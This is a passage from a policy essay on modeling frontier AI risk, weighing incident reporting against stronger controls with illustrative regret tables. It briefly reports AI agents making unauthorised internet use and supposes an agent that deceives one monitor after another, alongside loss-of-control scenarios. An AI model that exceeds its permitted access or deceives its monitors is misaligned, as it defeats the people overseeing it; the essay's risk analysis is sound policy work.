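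Nobody has a complete list of the ways frontier AI can fail, or reliable probabilities for the failures people have thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no agreement on which kind of risk model to use for which risk. Past incidents could supply some of the probabilities, but the records seldom have enough detail, and it is often unclear how much of the harm to attribute to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to how AI systems are made. Engineers design a reactor part by part, whereas a training process fits billions of numbers to data, so the developer has no blueprint of how the result works.

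The unauthorised internet use that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 shows why scoring is difficult. An analyst would have needed three probabilities: that the agents would go on to attack a real company, that nobody would stop them, and that the attack would cause a disaster. If the analyst could only place each between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the product could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion. The same event could be a significant precursor under the NRC's thresholds, or not a precursor at all.

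Multiplying the three figures also assumes that the steps are independent. Nuclear analysts have to allow for shared causes too, such as a flood that disables both generators. The problem is probably worse with AI, because an agent that can deceive one monitor may well deceive the next. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most current models of AI risk assume none are.

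*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes placing risks in broad bands instead of giving exact probabilities. Developers could also measure narrow failures through repeated tests, much as the nuclear industry does with pumps. For example, a company could issue thousands of harmless delete commands in a test environment and count how often its permission check failed to block them. An agency could use that failure rate and the number of agents in use to make a reasonable estimate of how many databases the same flaw threatened, but it could not make such an estimate for a loss of control that nobody has seen.

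The nuclear programme also had gaps while its models were immature. For 1990, Sattison reports 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts didn't assess because it was impractical or they lacked the information. The NRC still listed those events. Sattison adds that if a noteworthy event doesn't fit the risk models, the models may be inadequate. By the same reasoning, the AI incident reports that nobody can score may be the most informative.

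### A worked regret table

The claim that reporting is low-regret can be tested in the same rough way, by assigning numbers and checking which ones matter. Regret is the difference between the loss under a policy and the loss under the best available policy:

R(p, h) = L(p, h) − L(best, h)

Here L(p, h) is the expected loss in a year if a government chooses policy p and hypothesis h is true. It includes the harm that still happens and the cost of the policy. In this example, a policy counts as low-regret if R is at most 5 units under every hypothesis.

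One unit could stand for $30 million, a generous guess at what a narrow reporting duty would cost six leading developers in a year. A harm of 100 units is then $3 billion a year, equivalent to a 1% annual chance of a $300 billion disaster. Reporting costs 2 units, half for compliance and half for false alarms. "Controls" are stronger measures, such as compulsory outside testing and limits on what agents may do, and cost 15. All the numbers are illustrative:

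| Hypothesis | Expected harm with no new policy | Prevented by reporting alone | Prevented by controls alone | Prevented by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harms | 20 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Growing misuse | 40 | 5 | 20 | 24 |
| Loss of control after smaller failures | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Sudden catastrophe | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Slow social harms | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next table gives the total loss for each policy, with the regret in brackets:

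| Hypothesis | No new policy | Reporting | Controls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harms | 20 (3) | 17 (0) | 30 (13) | 29 (12) |
| Growing misuse | 40 (7) | 37 (4) | 35 (2) | 33 (0) |
| Loss of control after smaller failures | 100 (63) | 62 (25) | 55 (18) | 37 (0) |
| Sudden catastrophe | 100 (35) | 102 (37) | 65 (0) | 67 (2) |
| Slow social harms | 30 (0) | 32 (2) | 45 (15) | 47 (17) |

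A government that relied on reporting alone would have little to regret under three of the hypotheses. But its regret would be 25 units if a loss of control was coming and 37 if a sudden catastrophe was, because controls would have prevented much more harm. On these numbers, neither reporting nor any of the other three options is low-regret as a complete policy for AI.

Reporting does much better when added to whatever else a government has decided to do. Adding it to no policy, or to controls, reduces the total loss under the first three hypotheses and increases it by only 2 units under the other two. Supporters sometimes claim more, but this is the claim a legislature has to judge when voting on a reporting bill. It holds only if the bill leaves everything else unchanged.

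### When the addition stops being cheap

Four changes could push the extra loss from adding a reporting duty above 5 units:

| Change | Hypothesis under which it matters first | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance and false alarms cost more | Sudden catastrophe, slow social harms | More than 5 units in total |
| False reassurance makes people less careful | Sudden catastrophe | Expected harm rises by more than 3% |
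| Reporting replaces controls that a government would otherwise have adopted | Sudden catastrophe | More than 9% likely |
| Reporting leads to controls that turn out to be useless | Slow social harms | More than 20% likely |

Compliance costs alone would probably stay within the limit if the law applied only to a few large developers. A duty as broad as the proposed American cybersecurity rule would cost far more than 5 units. A serious false alarm could too, if an agency wrongly forced a widely used model off the market.

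A much smaller effect from false reassurance would undermine the case for reporting. Without controls, a sudden catastrophe has an expected harm of 100 units, so a 3% increase adds 3 units to the 2-unit burden of reporting itself. A company could easily cause an increase that large by cutting its testing budget after a year with few reported incidents. If the expected harm were 1,000 units, a 0.3% increase would add the same 3 units.

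A reporting law could displace controls because legislators have limited time and may feel they have dealt with AI once they have passed it. If displacement were certain, the loss under sudden catastrophe would be 102 units instead of 65. If displacement has probability s, the expected extra loss is 2 + 35s, which exceeds 5 when s is above about 0.086. However, displacing the controls would save money if the fears are exaggerated. Under the ordinary-harms hypothesis, the loss is 12 units lower with reporting alone than with reporting and controls together.

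California's record leaves it unclear how likely incident reporting is to replace stronger controls. SB 1047, the stronger bill that SB 53 seems to have replaced, was vetoed before SB 53 passed and might have failed anyway. Since then, incidents have helped revive proposals for stricter rules, so reports may be more likely to lead to controls than to displace them.

Opponents who fear a slippery slope are worried about the outcome in the last row. If any reports, including those of slow social harms, led to costly controls that prevented nothing, the reporting law would be partly responsible. Casper and colleagues' reply about persuasive evidence is fair but incomplete, because policymakers can also overreact to a vivid incident, and a 20% chance of that is plausible.

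A reporting duty can also stay within the limit and achieve almost nothing. The estimate of 40 units of prevented harm under the third hypothesis depends on developers reporting half of their warning events and the agency acting on the reports. If the reporting rate were 5% and the benefit fell in proportion to the chance of receiving any warning, reporting would prevent about 16 units. If the agency also acted on only one warning in four, as it might if it handled reports the way the FAA did near Reagan National, reporting would prevent about 4. After costs, the government would be 2 units better off, with 96 units of expected harm remaining.
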